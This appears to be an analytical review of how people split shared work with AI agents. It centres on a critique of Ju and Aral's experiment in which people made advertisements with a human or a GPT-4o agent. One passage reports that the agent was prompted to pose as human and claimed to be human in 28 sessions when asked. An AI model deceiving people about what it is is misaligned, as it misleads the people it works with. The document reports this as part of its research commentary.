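# Delegating to an AI agent or editing the work yourself: how people divide shared tasks and what it costs

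## The choice between handing work over and doing it by hand

An AI agent is an AI system that can act on a piece of work as well as answer questions about it. For example, it can rewrite a paragraph, run code or replace an image. Some writing, design and programming tools now put an agent inside the file a person already has open, so either of them can change it at any moment. The person then decides many times an hour, often without noticing, whether to leave the next piece to the agent or do it by hand. Researchers in human-computer interaction, economics and management have begun to record these decisions and measure how they affect the work and the people doing it.

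A librarian writing a one-page report on visitor numbers at a public library needs a paragraph explaining why visits fell in March. She can write it herself, or ask the agent for it and accept the draft unchanged. She can also check the agent's draft against the figures and fix the sentence that blames a closure that happened in April. Or she can work alongside the agent, writing the opening while it pulls the monthly totals and interrupting when it does something she doesn't want.

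The page is a *shared workspace*, meaning a document, canvas or code folder that the person and the agent can both change. *Delegation* means leaving a piece of the work to the agent, usually by instruction, and *direct editing* means changing the work by hand. *Steering* means giving further instructions that change what the agent does, either while it works or between attempts ("shorter, and drop the closure"). The librarian's *delegation share* is the percentage of characters in a writing session that come from the agent, so it is 60% if the agent produces 1,200 out of 2,000. The same measure works when the partner is a human colleague.

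Some decisions in the report have more than one defensible answer. For example, it could fairly open with the March fall or with the rise over the whole year. *Deferral* is when the librarian lets the agent's preference settle such a choice. *Output diversity* is how much the reports would differ if, say, forty librarians each wrote one, so it can only be seen across many people.

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) define delegation as a transfer of authority to carry out a task. They point out that this also gives the agent a good deal of discretion, because a short instruction rarely specifies how to do the task. An agent told to "explain the March fall", for example, has to choose the explanation itself.

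### Trust and reliance

*Trust* is a person's belief that the agent will do the task well and as intended, and researchers normally measure it by survey. *Reliance* is what the person does, such as accepting a draft or leaving it unchecked, whatever they say they believe. A librarian who hands over nine paragraphs in ten is relying on the agent and may also trust it, but her reliance alone doesn't show that she does.

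The distinction between trust and reliance comes from work on autopilots and industrial plants. Lee and See reviewed that work in *Trust in automation* (2004) and found that earlier writers had used "trust" to mean beliefs, attitudes, intentions and actions. They arranged these in a sequence, in which "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior." A person's beliefs about a machine shape their trust, which is the expectation that the machine will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Trust then influences whether they intend to use the machine, and they act on that intention if circumstances allow.

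According to Lee and See, whether a person intends to rely on a machine also depends on her workload, the risk she perceives, the effort of starting the machine and her confidence in her own ability. A shortage of time can then stop her from acting on that intention. So an operator can think highly of an automatic controller and still run the pump by hand. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, give reasons that fit office work better. The task may matter to the person, the stakes may be high, or she may want to be its author. For example, a library director may write a thank-you letter to a donor herself even if she thinks the agent writes well.

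*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure trust and reliance, notes that people may also have to rely on a system they do not trust highly. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI but relied more on AI. That study drew on interviews and think-aloud sessions, so it is better evidence for why trust and reliance differ than for how often they do.

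Reliance also affects trust. Lee and See observe that people learn about automation mostly by using it, and that when a machine carries out actions, there may be no other way to see how it performs. A librarian who always types her own paragraphs never finds out how well the agent would have done, so any doubts she started with remain.

### The costs in one line

Even a person with a perfectly accurate view of the agent has to decide whether handing over is worth the trouble. The costs fit into one inequality, which is a bookkeeping device and not a finding about how people decide. Hand the piece over when

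s + w + c + p[d·r + (1 − d)·L] < T

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example (times in minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| s | instructing the agent | 3 |
| w | waiting for it | 0 |
| c | checking the draft | 5 |
| p | chance that the draft has a flaw | 0.3 |
| d | chance that checking finds the flaw | 0.9 or 0.2 |
| r | repairing a flaw that checking finds | 10 |
| L | loss from a flaw that checking misses | 120 |
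| T | doing the piece by hand | 30 |

Suppose the librarian knows the March figures well and would catch nine flaws in ten. Instructing and checking take 8 minutes, and flaws add an average of 0.3 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 120) = 6.3 minutes, for a total of 14.3. She should hand the paragraph over. With the same agent and draft, a new colleague who would catch only one flaw in five also spends 8 minutes instructing and checking, but flaws add an average of 0.3 × (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 120) = 29.4 minutes, for a total of 37.4. The colleague should write it by hand. With these numbers, handing the work over is the better choice when d, the share of flaws caught, is above about 0.42.

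Even accurate timing would rank the two in the wrong order. Without L, which comes later, the librarian spends 10.7 minutes on average and her colleague spends 8.6, because someone who finds fewer flaws spends less time repairing them. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), whose model has nearly the same terms, describes two hypothetical analysts with an AI draft of a brief that would take ninety minutes to write by hand. One checks it against company filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six minutes, with both errors still in the brief. People also misjudge how much time AI saves them.

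Reading for longer would barely help the weak checker. Lijo borrows a formula from the theory of searching for hidden objects, in which the chance of finding a flaw within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find a flaw that is there. For a colleague who catches a fifth of flaws in five minutes, κ is about 22 minutes. The total is lowest if she reads for just under nine minutes, but it only falls from 37.4 to 37.1. Making flaws easier to see, for instance by linking each figure to its source, would help her more.

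Trust enters this account mainly through p, because a person who believes the agent errs less often than it does will check less. Lijo calculates the effect for someone who underestimates the error rate tenfold, with a κ of 5 minutes and an agent that errs often enough to still be worth checking. That person saves about 12 minutes of working time but loses 33.5 minutes once the missed errors are counted. The supporting experiment used an AI model as the checker, so it tests the arithmetic more than it tests how people behave. When the prompt gave an error rate of 3% and the true rate was 30%, the model looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure remained in 22.5% of the briefs. When the prompt gave the true rate, no wrong figures remained.

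The time spent giving instructions, s, was a problem long before chatbots. Kirlik (1991), in *Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction*, studied five people who each flew a simulated helicopter while also typing commands to other aircraft. The experimenters expected them to switch on the autopilot before typing and take back control afterwards, but none of them did. Switching it on took 5 to 10 seconds and a bout of typing lasted only 5 to 15, so Kirlik concluded that many of the pilots may have been acting sensibly. He compared this to using a computer to multiply 28 by 34, which is far faster than doing it by hand only if the time spent writing the program isn't counted. Plain-language instructions have made s much smaller, but fixing a comma by hand is still quicker than describing which one to fix.

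For larger jobs, checking can take most of the time. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks, compared delegating with working by hand on 220 tasks. Experts reported that the tasks took them an average of 404 minutes by hand, a figure that other professionals checked, and monitoring software recorded an average of 109 minutes for reviewing a model's attempt. GPT-5 produced its attempts about 90 times faster than the experts, and graders preferred them to the expert's work 39% of the time. If the expert reviews one attempt and redoes the task whenever it falls short, delegating is only 1.12 times faster than working by hand. With repeated attempts, it is 1.39 times faster.

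GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models should fail less often, but the 109 minutes is time people spend reading. Lijo calculates that with that much review, the speedup could not exceed about 3.6 even if every draft were perfect. Patwardhan and colleagues also gave the models finished instructions, which sets s at zero, and they acknowledge leaving out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which belongs in L.

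### What the inequality leaves out

One limitation of this comparison is that it treats work done by hand as flawless. Suppose the new colleague, typing the paragraph unaided, would leave a flaw in one paragraph out of ten, and each flaw would take up the same 120 minutes. Doing it by hand then takes an average of 30 + 0.1 × 120, or 42 minutes, so handing over at 37.4 minutes is the better choice despite the weak checking. The same is true whenever more than about one in sixteen paragraphs typed by hand would be flawed.

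*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a formal model that includes the worker's own failures. The worker chooses how often to delegate and how carefully to check. For any given amount of checking, the payoff changes linearly with the amount delegated, so the best choice is nearly always to delegate everything or nothing, and a tiny difference in checking ability can flip it. Real people surely make less extreme choices, but if the model is roughly right, two colleagues with almost equal skill and the same opinion of the agent could leave opposite records of who did what.

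Huang and colleagues also separate the worker's losses from the institution's. If the library's board bears the whole loss from a missed flaw, the new colleague's own L is zero. Her total for delegating drops from 37.4 minutes to 8.6, and she hands the paragraph over. Her choice is reasonable for her but bad for the library, and an observer can learn very little from it about how much she trusts the agent.

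The example also assumes that every missed flaw adds the same amount of time and that every flaw is equally likely to be caught. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users of AI agents to rate different failures, and the failures they rated as more severe were also the ones they considered harder to notice. These are perceptions, but if the pattern holds, it raises the total. If half the flaws add 20 minutes when missed and half add 220, the average is still 120. If the librarian catches all the minor flaws and 80% of the serious ones, her average detection rate is still 0.9, but her total rises from 14.3 minutes to 17.3.

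Taste is harder to fit into the inequality. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) lists features of a task that bear on delegation, including how hard the result is to validate, whether the effects can be undone, and how far success is a matter of preference. The first belongs in c and d, and the second in L. The third has no good place, because p has no definite value if nobody can say whether opening with the March fall is a flaw. Deferral happens on such questions of preference, where a check against the figures would find nothing wrong.

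By writing the paragraph herself, the librarian also learns why visits fell, which will help when the board asks. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes delegation as a way to get more done while becoming less engaged with the output, and advises people to check selectively and take the work back when it falls short. If she delegates for months, she may lose some skill. She may also enjoy writing, or want the page to be hers. The inequality would explain nothing if we converted these factors into minutes, for example by counting a pleasant half hour as ten, because we could invent enough minutes to make it fit any choice.

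### Asking a colleague and asking an agent

The inequality also leaves out embarrassment, which can decide whether people delegate to each other. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2026) gives several reasons why delegating to a teammate is awkward. Norms of fairness discourage giving someone else the larger share, people worry about overburdening a partner, and a favor creates a debt. Teams also face an economic problem, because each member has a reason to slack when it is hard to see who contributed what. An AI agent has no social standing to protect and expects no favor in return, so Ju and Aral reason that people may hand work to it more readily.

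The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* fit that reasoning, since social barriers kept them from the experts they trusted. So does a 2000 experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, which Lee and See describe. Participants ran a simulated pasteurization plant and could delegate control of a pump. An automatic controller always ran the pump, but some participants thought it was another operator. In that group, those who believed they seemed less trustworthy to others delegated more. This belief made no difference among participants who knew they were delegating to a machine. The experimenters suggested that people feel they share responsibility with a human partner but keep it themselves when they delegate to a machine. If so, an agent removes the social deterrent to delegating but adds another, because people still feel responsible for the work.

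People may still feel some of the social discomfort of delegating when they hand work to an AI agent. Ju and Aral cite earlier research showing that people apply politeness, turn-taking and fairness to computers by default. A librarian who has sent back two drafts may hesitate to send back a third, even though another revision wouldn't inconvenience the agent.

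## Making advertisements with a person or an AI: how the split was measured and how it shifted

Ju and Aral tested this reasoning by randomly assigning people to make advertisements with another person or with an AI agent. They recruited participants in the United States in October 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The October 2026 version of their paper covers 2,234 people, of whom 1,258 worked with an agent and 976 worked with each other in pairs. Each team had 40 minutes to make as many ads as it could for a think tank's annual report.

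Each ad had an image, a headline, a line of main text and a description. The partners worked on Pairit, a platform that Ju and Aral built for the experiment and first called MindMeld. The ad appeared in a panel on the left, with a chat window on the right. Both partners could type in the same text boxes, pick an image from a set or have the image generator DALL-E 3 make a new one. Each saw the other's changes as they happened, much as in Google Docs. After the team submitted an ad, the panel reset and they could start another.

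Participants received $9, and two of them won prizes of $100. More ads meant a better chance of a prize, "but not if the ads are of low quality." Participants lost very little by submitting a flawed ad, so L in the inequality was small. Even someone who doubted the agent had little reason to check its work closely, so the experiment is a poor guide to what people do when mistakes have serious consequences.

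Random assignment should make the two groups alike at the start, and in the first version of the paper, from March 2025, they did not differ significantly in age, gender or personality. The uneven group sizes are a small concern. About 2,500 people entered the study, and if the platform assigned half of them to each condition, nearly all the losses came from the human condition. Unlike an agent, a human partner has to turn up, so the people who remained in the human pairs may have been a little more patient than the rest.

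Pairit timestamped every keystroke, message, text edit, image selection, request for a generated image and submission. The first version lists 183,691 messages and 1,960,095 text edits for 11,138 ads. That is about 176 edits per ad, so an "edit" in this log can't be much more than a keystroke.

### The agent and its instructions

The agent ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 that is now far behind the best ones. Every 10 seconds, the platform sent it the state of the session, including the task, the current text, a screenshot of the image, the chat so far and a record of its own actions. The model then sent a message, edited the text, selected an image, generated one or waited. A full session had about 240 of these turns. The agent could do everything a human partner could except submit, so the person always decided when an ad was finished. Before acting, the model also had to answer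 questions about how the collaboration was going. Ju and Aral developed these by trial and error to prevent problems such as repeating the same message.

The agent's prompt matters for interpreting the results. Ju and Aral told the agent to pretend to be human and to write the way people text, with "nah" or "lol" where it fit. In capital letters, they told it to take no action without consulting its partner and to ask for confirmation each time. If the partner went quiet, the agent could ask a question or make a suggestion. It could also hand work back by asking the person to do something. The instructions ended with "Prioritize user engagement over actions."

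The platform also gave each agent a random personality. The prompt described someone either high or low, with equal probability, in each of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, which makes 32 possible personalities. A companion paper, *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025), and an article from MIT Sloan present this as a way of matching agents to people, since the right agent for one person may be the wrong one for another. There is little evidence that such matching affects how people divide the work. The first version of the ad paper tested 125 combinations of an agent trait, a human trait and an outcome such as messages or edits. Five were statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and chance alone would produce about six. Ju and Aral also have a commercial interest in personalization. They disclose in the companion paper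 that they cofounded Pairium, which distributes Pairit and sells AI personalization services.

The experiment compares a human stranger with this particular agent, including its speed, its chattiness and its habit of asking first. Any of these traits could cause a difference between the two conditions.

### The delegation share

Ju and Aral measure the split by counting characters. If the person contributes h characters and the partner contributes a, the delegation share is

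1 − h / (h + a)

If someone types 300 characters and the agent supplies 420, the agent's share is 1 − 300/720, or 0.58. On average, agents also supplied 58% of the text in their sessions, while in human pairs the partner supplied 50%.

The delegation shares in a human pair always average 50%, even if one person types everything, because whatever one person leaves undone the other does. If one person types 600 characters and the other types 120, their delegation shares are 0.17 and 0.83, which average 0.50. The comparison of 58% with 50% therefore shows that the agent wrote somewhat more than the person it worked with, but it can't show whether people are more willing to delegate to an AI than to a human. Knowing how unevenly the human pairs split the work would help answer that, but the 50% average doesn't show it.

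The share also leaves out images, so a participant who let the agent write every word but chose every image would have a share of 1. This omission matters because people with an agent seem to have moved some of their effort to the images. In the first version, they selected images about 31 times each, compared with 23 times for people in human pairs.

### Fewer edits and more messages

The number of direct edits is more informative because nothing forces it toward a particular value. People working with an agent made 73% fewer direct edits to the text than people working with another person, and sent 56% more messages. We would expect this if they were asking the agent to change the text instead of editing it themselves.

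The chat messages fit this too. In the first version, Ju and Aral had a language model label every message. Messages about the ad's content in human-AI teams contained more suggestions, instructions and judgments, while those in human pairs contained more confusion and requests for clarification. Participants who sent more messages tended to make fewer edits, but the correlation was only −0.17. Ju and Aral report this figure as R², which can't be negative, so it is presumably the plain correlation. If it pools the two conditions, it partly reflects the difference between them. It is weak support for the idea that each person was giving instructions instead of typing.

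A 73% drop in editing can be consistent with a delegation share of only 58% if the agent also entered less text than a human partner would. Suppose a person in a human pair types 1,000 characters and a person with an agent types 270. If the agent also typed 1,000, the delegation share would be 79%. For a share of 58%, it would need to type only about 370. This estimate is rough, because edits aren't quite characters and an average of shares isn't the share of the averages. But a model that delivers a finished sentence in one go would plausibly leave fewer typos and abandoned half-sentences in the log. If so, the 58% understates how much people reduced their typing.

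Human-AI teams edited less and messaged more than human pairs from the start. In the first tenth of the session, which is four minutes if a team used its full time, human-AI teams made 8.5 edits and exchanged 3.9 messages a minute, while human pairs made 42 edits and exchanged 1.6 messages. After that, the human pairs sped up to between 69 and 83 edits a minute, and the human-AI teams made 11 or 12. Trust that people built up by watching the agent work can't explain a gap that appeared this early. People may have arrived with some trust from using other chatbots, or the agent's quick messages may have set the pattern before they had typed much.

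Human-AI teams also stayed on topic more than human pairs did. About 55% of their messages were about the ad or how to make it throughout the session, while in human pairs this share fell from 41% in the first third to 31% in the last. Much of the difference comes from the agent's own messages, though. Among messages that people sent, the difference was about 6 percentage points in the first version.

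### Errors in the count

In the human-AI sessions, Ju and Aral attribute any change of more than 10 characters in one step to the agent, presumably because people type one letter at a time. But a participant who pastes in a sentence from the annual report, a line from an earlier ad, or text written with ChatGPT in another window also adds to the agent's total. The rule could also wrongly credit the person when the agent swaps one short word for another, but a pasted sentence shifts the count much more.

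Even a little pasting could distort the measured share. In the example with 300 and 420 characters, suppose the person had pasted 60 of the 420 characters credited to the agent. The true share would be 360/720, or 50%, so misattributing one character in twelve would create the whole gap between 50% and 58%.

The agent's rewrites also raise the delegation share. For example, a participant might type a 100-character sentence and ask the agent to make it livelier. The agent might replace it with a 130-character sentence that keeps most of the participant's words. If all 130 characters count as the agent's, the delegation share is 130/230, or 0.57, even though the agent made only a light edit.

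Even a perfect count would mix text that people asked the agent to write with text it wrote unasked, which it could do whatever the prompt required. A participant who sees a headline appear, finds it good enough and moves on has relied on the agent without deciding to delegate anything. People kept roughly three-quarters of the text that agents contributed, but the share counts all the text produced in the session, including what people later threw away.

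The drop in direct edits is harder to explain by pasting. In the first version, people in human pairs averaged 1,367 edits and people with an agent averaged 393. Pasting could account for that gap only if people with an agent each pasted nearly a thousand keystrokes' worth of text and people in human pairs pasted almost none.

I would put less weight on the rise in messages, because the prompt made the agent ask questions, and answering them adds messages. The first version's totals allow a rough check. People with an agent sent about 35 messages each, and people in human pairs sent about 21.5. Subtracting all the human messages from the 183,691 in the log leaves about 117,000 from agents, or 93 per session. People with an agent therefore sent about 0.4 messages for each one they received, compared with one in human pairs. Some of their extra messages surely steered the agent, but many may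 have been little more than "yes, go ahead." An agent that worked without asking questions could have produced a higher delegation share and fewer messages.

### Four versions of the figures

Ju and Aral have put out four versions of the paper, and the headline figures moved a lot along the way.

| Version | People | Messages sent by people with an AI partner | Their direct text editing |
|---|---|---|---|
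| First (March 2025), abstract | 2,310 | 137% more | 20% less |
| First, results section | 2,310 | 45% more | 60% less |
| Second (2025), abstract | 2,310 | 63% more | 71% less |
| Fourth (October 2026) | 2,234 | 56% more | 73% less |

The first version's figures conflict with one another. In its regression tables, people working with an agent sent 13.7 more messages than the 21.5 in human pairs and made 974 fewer edits than the 1,367 there. That is 64% more messages and 71% fewer edits, so Ju and Aral's figures in the second version look like a corrected reading of the same results. The first version's introduction also gives a figure of 84% fewer edits, but that compares whole teams, so it compares two people's edits with one person's.

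The later change came with a smaller sample. All 76 people removed from the analysis were in the human condition, which shrank from 1,052 people to 976. In the first version, those 1,052 people were in 576 teams, too many for every team to have two members, so some people had no partner in the data. If most of the 76 had typed and chatted very little, removing them would raise the averages for human pairs. That would shrink the difference in messages and widen the difference in edits, and both figures did change in those directions.

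In every version, people with an agent wrote more messages and edited less, so the basic result did not change. The October 2026 figures are the ones to use, but older ones still circulate. For example, Bloomberg Government's *AI Agents Make Humans More Productive, MIT Researchers Say* gives the first version's 60% gain in productivity per worker, which became 73% in the second version.

### Praise and trust

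The results so far all concern reliance. Ju and Aral surveyed participants about the partnership only after the session, and in the first version people with an agent rated the teamwork about the same as people in human pairs did. Nobody asked participants during the task how well they expected their partner to write, so Ju and Aral looked at what happened after praise to get closer to those expectations.

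The researchers used a small language model to find the first message in each session in which a person said something positive about their partner's work, then compared the three minutes after that message with the three minutes before it. Because each session is compared with itself, stable differences between teams, such as typing speed, don't affect the result. The ranges in the table are 95% margins calculated from the paper's standard errors.

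| Change after the first praise | AI partner | Human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's share of the text, percentage points | +6.6 (4.1 to 9.1) | −2.5 (−6.6 to 1.6) |
| Partner's writing rate, characters a minute | +27.4 (14 to 41) | +26.4 (−22 to 75) |

Ju and Aral conclude that signs of competence lead people to hand over more, but only when the partner is an AI. The first row supports this, since a rise of 6.6 points is well outside the range for human pairs. The second row doesn't, because both kinds of partner wrote about 27 more characters a minute after the praise. The human estimate is also so imprecise that the true change could have been a fall, or a rise more than twice as large as the agent's.

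Human partners may have written faster without gaining share because the person who praised them also started writing faster. If so, human and AI partners responded to praise in the same way, but people joined in the writing after praising a human and left the writing to the agent after praising an AI. The data are too imprecise to establish this. The shares also come from fewer sessions than the writing rates (743 against 1,168 with an AI partner, and 298 against 421 in human pairs), probably because a share can't be calculated when nobody writes in one of the three-minute windows.

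Timing is a rival explanation. People start a session by reading the task and saying hello, with no text yet to praise. The first compliment probably comes early, around the time the writing gets going. If so, the three minutes after it will contain more writing than the three minutes before, whatever anyone believes about their partner. Human pairs did speed up, from 42 edits a minute in the first tenth of the session to 69 in the second. Comparing each session with itself doesn't rule this out, because the speed-up happens within the session. A better test would compare each session with others that had reached the same minute without any praise.

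Another explanation, which seems to me at least as likely as trust, is that the agent was instructed to ask before it acted. If it proposes a headline in the chat and the participant replies that it sounds great, that praise also gives the agent permission to type the headline in, so its share goes up over the next few minutes. A human partner can type without waiting for permission, so praise wouldn't cause the same jump. Rerunning the experiment with some agents that are free to write without asking would help separate the two explanations.

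### Recognizing the partner

People can treat a partner differently for being an AI only if they realize it is one. Of the 1,010 people paired with an AI agent who answered the question afterward, 954 (94.5%) said they had believed their partner was an AI.

In 97 of the 1,258 sessions, the participant asked about the partner's identity or named a system such as ChatGPT. The agent admitted to being an AI in 37 of these, claimed to be human in 28 and avoided the question in 32, so GPT-4o often did not follow its instruction to pose as human. Among survey respondents whose agent had claimed to be human, 96% still said they had thought it was an AI.

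Only 56 people failed to recognize the agent, which is too few to show how recognition affects delegation. Their average delegation share was 0.53, against 0.60 for those who recognized it. The 95% range around 0.53 runs from about 0.44 to 0.61, which includes both an even split and the average for everyone else. That range is too wide to confirm that recognition accounts for most of the distance from an even split, which is what the two averages alone would suggest.

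A larger group wouldn't solve the problem, because the direction of cause would still be unclear. An agent that inserts a polished sentence all at once reveals that it is an AI and also raises its own share, so heavy use of the agent could be why people recognized it. The survey also doesn't show when people realized this, and someone who realized it only in the last five minutes had spent 35 minutes working with what they took to be a person.

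Ju and Aral's results can't separate how people treat a partner they know to be an AI from how they respond to one that writes quickly and keeps asking what to do next. The experiment changed the partner itself, and nearly everyone then worked out whether they were working with a person or an AI. Separating the two effects would take a design like that of the pasteurization experiment Lee and See describe, which varied only what participants believed about the pump controller.

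## What handing over the text did to quality, quantity and variety

A person working with the agent submitted 5.8 ads on average, and a human pair submitted 7.6. Ju and Aral count about 3.85 ads for each member of a pair and report that people with an agent made 50% more ads per worker. Per team, they made 24% fewer. The relevant figure depends on what the second person would otherwise be doing. An employer who split up a pair and gave each person an agent would get about 11.6 ads in the time the pair took to make 7.6.

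The experiment can't show how much of this the agent contributed, because nobody made ads alone. Human pairs have to talk and wait for each other, and on Pairit both partners had to confirm an ad before it counted. A person with an agent could submit at will, as could someone working alone. The agent added 0.8 ads if that person would have made five alone, but slowed them down if they would have made seven.

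In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) made the missing comparison on a different task, product development. They randomly assigned 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble to work with or without AI, and either alone or with a colleague. Individuals with AI performed as well as teams without it. This makes it more plausible that an AI can stand in for a second person, although the study measured how well people performed, not how much they produced.

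### Better text and slightly worse images

Ju and Aral recruited another 1,168 people to rate the ads. Each rater saw 40 ads mocked up as sponsored posts and gave scores from 1 to 7 for the text, the image and how likely they were to click. Ads from human-AI teams scored 0.323 higher on text and 0.136 lower on images. The scores for likelihood of clicking were practically the same.

Much of the gain in text quality may come from having fewer ads with missing text. Raters judged the statement "The text is present, clear, relevant, and engaging", so an ad with an empty field should score badly. People with an agent filled in the headline, the main text and the description 15 to 17 percentage points more often than human pairs did. If missing text lowers an ad's score by two points, a difference of 16 percentage points would account for the whole gain (0.16 × 2 = 0.32). If it lowers the score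 by one point, it would account for half. Comparing only the complete ads would help show whether the agent also improved the writing or mainly made sure that there was some copy.

Ju and Aral suggest that human-AI teams produced weaker images because GPT-4o was a poor judge of pictures, and because two people who disagree about a picture tend to end up with one they both like. Human pairs may also have tried harder. They generated about 0.22 new images a minute, compared with about 0.13 for human-AI teams, or roughly 1.2 and 0.9 images per finished ad. With the number of ads and other activity held constant, each additional image a person generated was associated with a 0.029-point higher image rating.

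Newer evidence on dividing image work with AI is mixed. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* describes a field study on Google's advertising network. Image ads made entirely by AI had a click-through rate 19% higher than human-made ones. Ads in which an AI altered a human's picture, for instance by changing the background, did no better than the originals and sometimes did worse.

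### More similar ads

To measure output diversity, Ju and Aral converted each ad's text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They averaged the embeddings in each condition to find its center, then measured how far each ad was from the center of its own condition. For an ad with embedding e and a center c, the distance is

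1 − (e · c) / (|e| |c|)

The measure is zero when the two lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. It averaged roughly 0.30 for human pairs and was 0.094 lower for human-AI teams.

Those distances are easier to interpret as similarities between ads. Because OpenAI scales its embeddings to a length of 1, two ads drawn at random have an average similarity of (1 − D)², where D is the average distance from the center. That gives about 0.49 for human pairs and 0.62 for human-AI teams, on a scale where identical texts score 1.

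Every agent ran on the same model with nearly the same prompt, so 1,258 people had more or less the same partner, and we should expect some loss of variety. Missing text could exaggerate the loss, though, because an ad with only a headline is likely to be far from the center without being original. Advertisers often run many versions and keep the ones that work, so if the loss is real, they have less to choose from even when the average ad is better.

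### The test on X

Ju and Aral then ran 2,000 of the ads on the social network X for 20 days in early 2025. X displayed them 4.9 million times and people clicked 7,546 times, fewer than four per ad. Ads from the two kinds of team had similar click-through rates, costs per click and reading times for the linked report. The 95% range for the difference in click-through rate runs from about 6% lower for human-AI ads to about 4% higher, so a large advantage for either kind of team is unlikely.

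Ju and Aral argue that this overall tie hides a gain from better text. In the field sample, human-AI ads scored 0.322 points higher on text quality, and each extra point went with about 3.5% more clicks per view. They multiply these two estimates to get about 1% more clicks. At a click rate of 0.14%, that is one or two extra clicks for every 100,000 times X displays an ad. The same calculation gives about 2% more reading time.

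The gain through text is only part of the total effect on clicks. All the other differences between the ads are estimated to reduce clicks by about 2%, so human-AI ads get about 1% fewer clicks overall, which is well within the noise. The link between text and clicks is only a correlation, because Ju and Aral randomly assigned partners to people but did not randomly assign text quality to ads. The link between text and reading time shrinks by more than half and loses statistical significance when every view, rather than every ad, counts equally.

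Other comparisons of AI and human advertising also have conflicting results. Syracuse University's *Newhouse Research Finds AI Ads Fall Short on Sales Impact* (2026) describes a test of 20 ads with 3,000 people, in which human-made ads scored slightly higher on predicted sales. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, found AI-written ads more persuasive. Both compare ads made by AI with ads made by people, so they provide little evidence about how the two should share the work.

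### What heavier delegation went with

People in the human-AI teams differed in how much of the text they left to the agent, and Ju and Aral related each person's delegation share to the results. Their slopes show the difference in results between a share of 0, where the agent writes nothing, and a share of 1, where it writes everything. The table rescales the slopes to a more realistic increase, from half of the text to four-fifths.

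| Outcome | Slope | Share rises from 0.5 to 0.8 | 95% range for that rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text rating | +0.302 | +0.09 | 0.05 to 0.13 |
| Image rating | +0.132 | +0.04 | 0.00 to 0.08 (not significant) |
| Distance from the center | −0.083 | −0.025 | −0.032 to −0.018 |
| Ads submitted | −1.38 | −0.41 | −0.76 to −0.07 |

Handing over that much more text was associated with a difference of less than a tenth of a point in text quality. It was also associated with slightly fewer ads, which is odd if delegation made people productive. Ju and Aral suggest that heavy delegators were less engaged. These workers may also have spent more time waiting for the agent to ask permission and act. Whatever the reason, the 50% gain in ads per worker must have come from something other than a high delegation share.

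More direct editing was also associated with better text. Each additional thousand edits came with a text rating 0.137 points higher in human pairs and about 0.11 points higher for people with an agent. People with an agent made only about 380 edits each, so doubling their editing would correspond to a rating increase of about 0.04 points.

Delegating and editing both went with better text. These findings are compatible because the delegation share is a ratio, so a person can type more and still have a higher share if the agent's contribution grows faster. Perhaps the text was better when more writing and rewriting went into it, whoever did the work.

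Editing doesn't reliably improve a text, however. In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), people revised abstracts that either AI or humans had written, making about 300 edits to each. The edits improved weak passages but tended to harm the best ones, and the final abstracts were no better overall. So the people who edited their ads more may just have been more careful.

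We can use the slopes to roughly estimate how much of the text gain delegation could explain. The partner's share of the text was 0.083 higher with an agent than in human pairs. Multiplying that by the slope of 0.302 gives 0.025, or about 8% of the 0.323 gain. But this treats a sentence from a human partner as equivalent to one from the agent. If we instead count only AI-written text, the share rises from 0 in human pairs to 0.583 with an agent. That gives 0.583 × 0.302 = 0.176, or about 54% of the gain. By the same two calculations, delegation could explain 7% or about half of the lost variety.

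The gap between 8% and 54% comes entirely from the choice of baseline, and neither figure is causal. Ju and Aral assigned the partner, but the participants decided how much to hand over. Someone who gives clear instructions may get both more text and better text from the agent. In that case, the slope partly measures her skill at instructing the agent, and a less skilled person who delegated more wouldn't get the same benefit.

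### Messages about the task

Ju and Aral make a stronger claim about how people talked to the agent. They say in their abstract that task-oriented communication in human-AI teams produced more and better ads, with no loss of diversity. In their regression, they report the slope for human pairs and how much it differs for human-AI teams, so the slope for human-AI teams is the sum of the two. Each slope is the change in the outcome as the share of a person's messages that are about the task goes from none to all.

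| Outcome | Human pairs | Difference with an agent | Human-AI teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads submitted | −4.19 | +4.69 | +0.50 |
| Text rating | −0.42 | +0.75 | +0.33 |
| Image rating | −0.28 | +0.52 | +0.24 |
| Distance from the center | +0.011 | −0.035 | −0.024 |

The sum for ads is close to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.8 ads in either direction if we treat the two groups as independent. Talking about the task was associated with fewer ads in human pairs and made no clear difference with an agent, so the data don't support the claim about productivity. They give more support to the claim about quality, since the sums for text and images are both larger than chance would easily produce.

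The claim about diversity seems to misread a slope near zero. Such a slope means that human-AI teams' ads were about equally similar to each other whether or not the teams talked mostly about the task, and these ads were already more similar than those of human pairs.

Ju and Aral also say that task-focused teams overcame the agent's weakness with images. At a slope of 0.24, closing the image gap of 0.136 would require the share of messages about the task to rise by 57 percentage points. That share was already just under half for people with an agent, so the rise would take it slightly above 100%, which is impossible.

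### Assigning the division of work

An experiment can avoid self-selection by telling people which parts of the work to hand over. In an early example, *Large Language Model in Creative Work*, Chen and Chan (2024) had experts and nonexperts write ad copy and counted the clicks it received on social media. Some participants used a language model as a "ghostwriter," which did most of the writing, and others used it as a "sounding board," which commented on their drafts.

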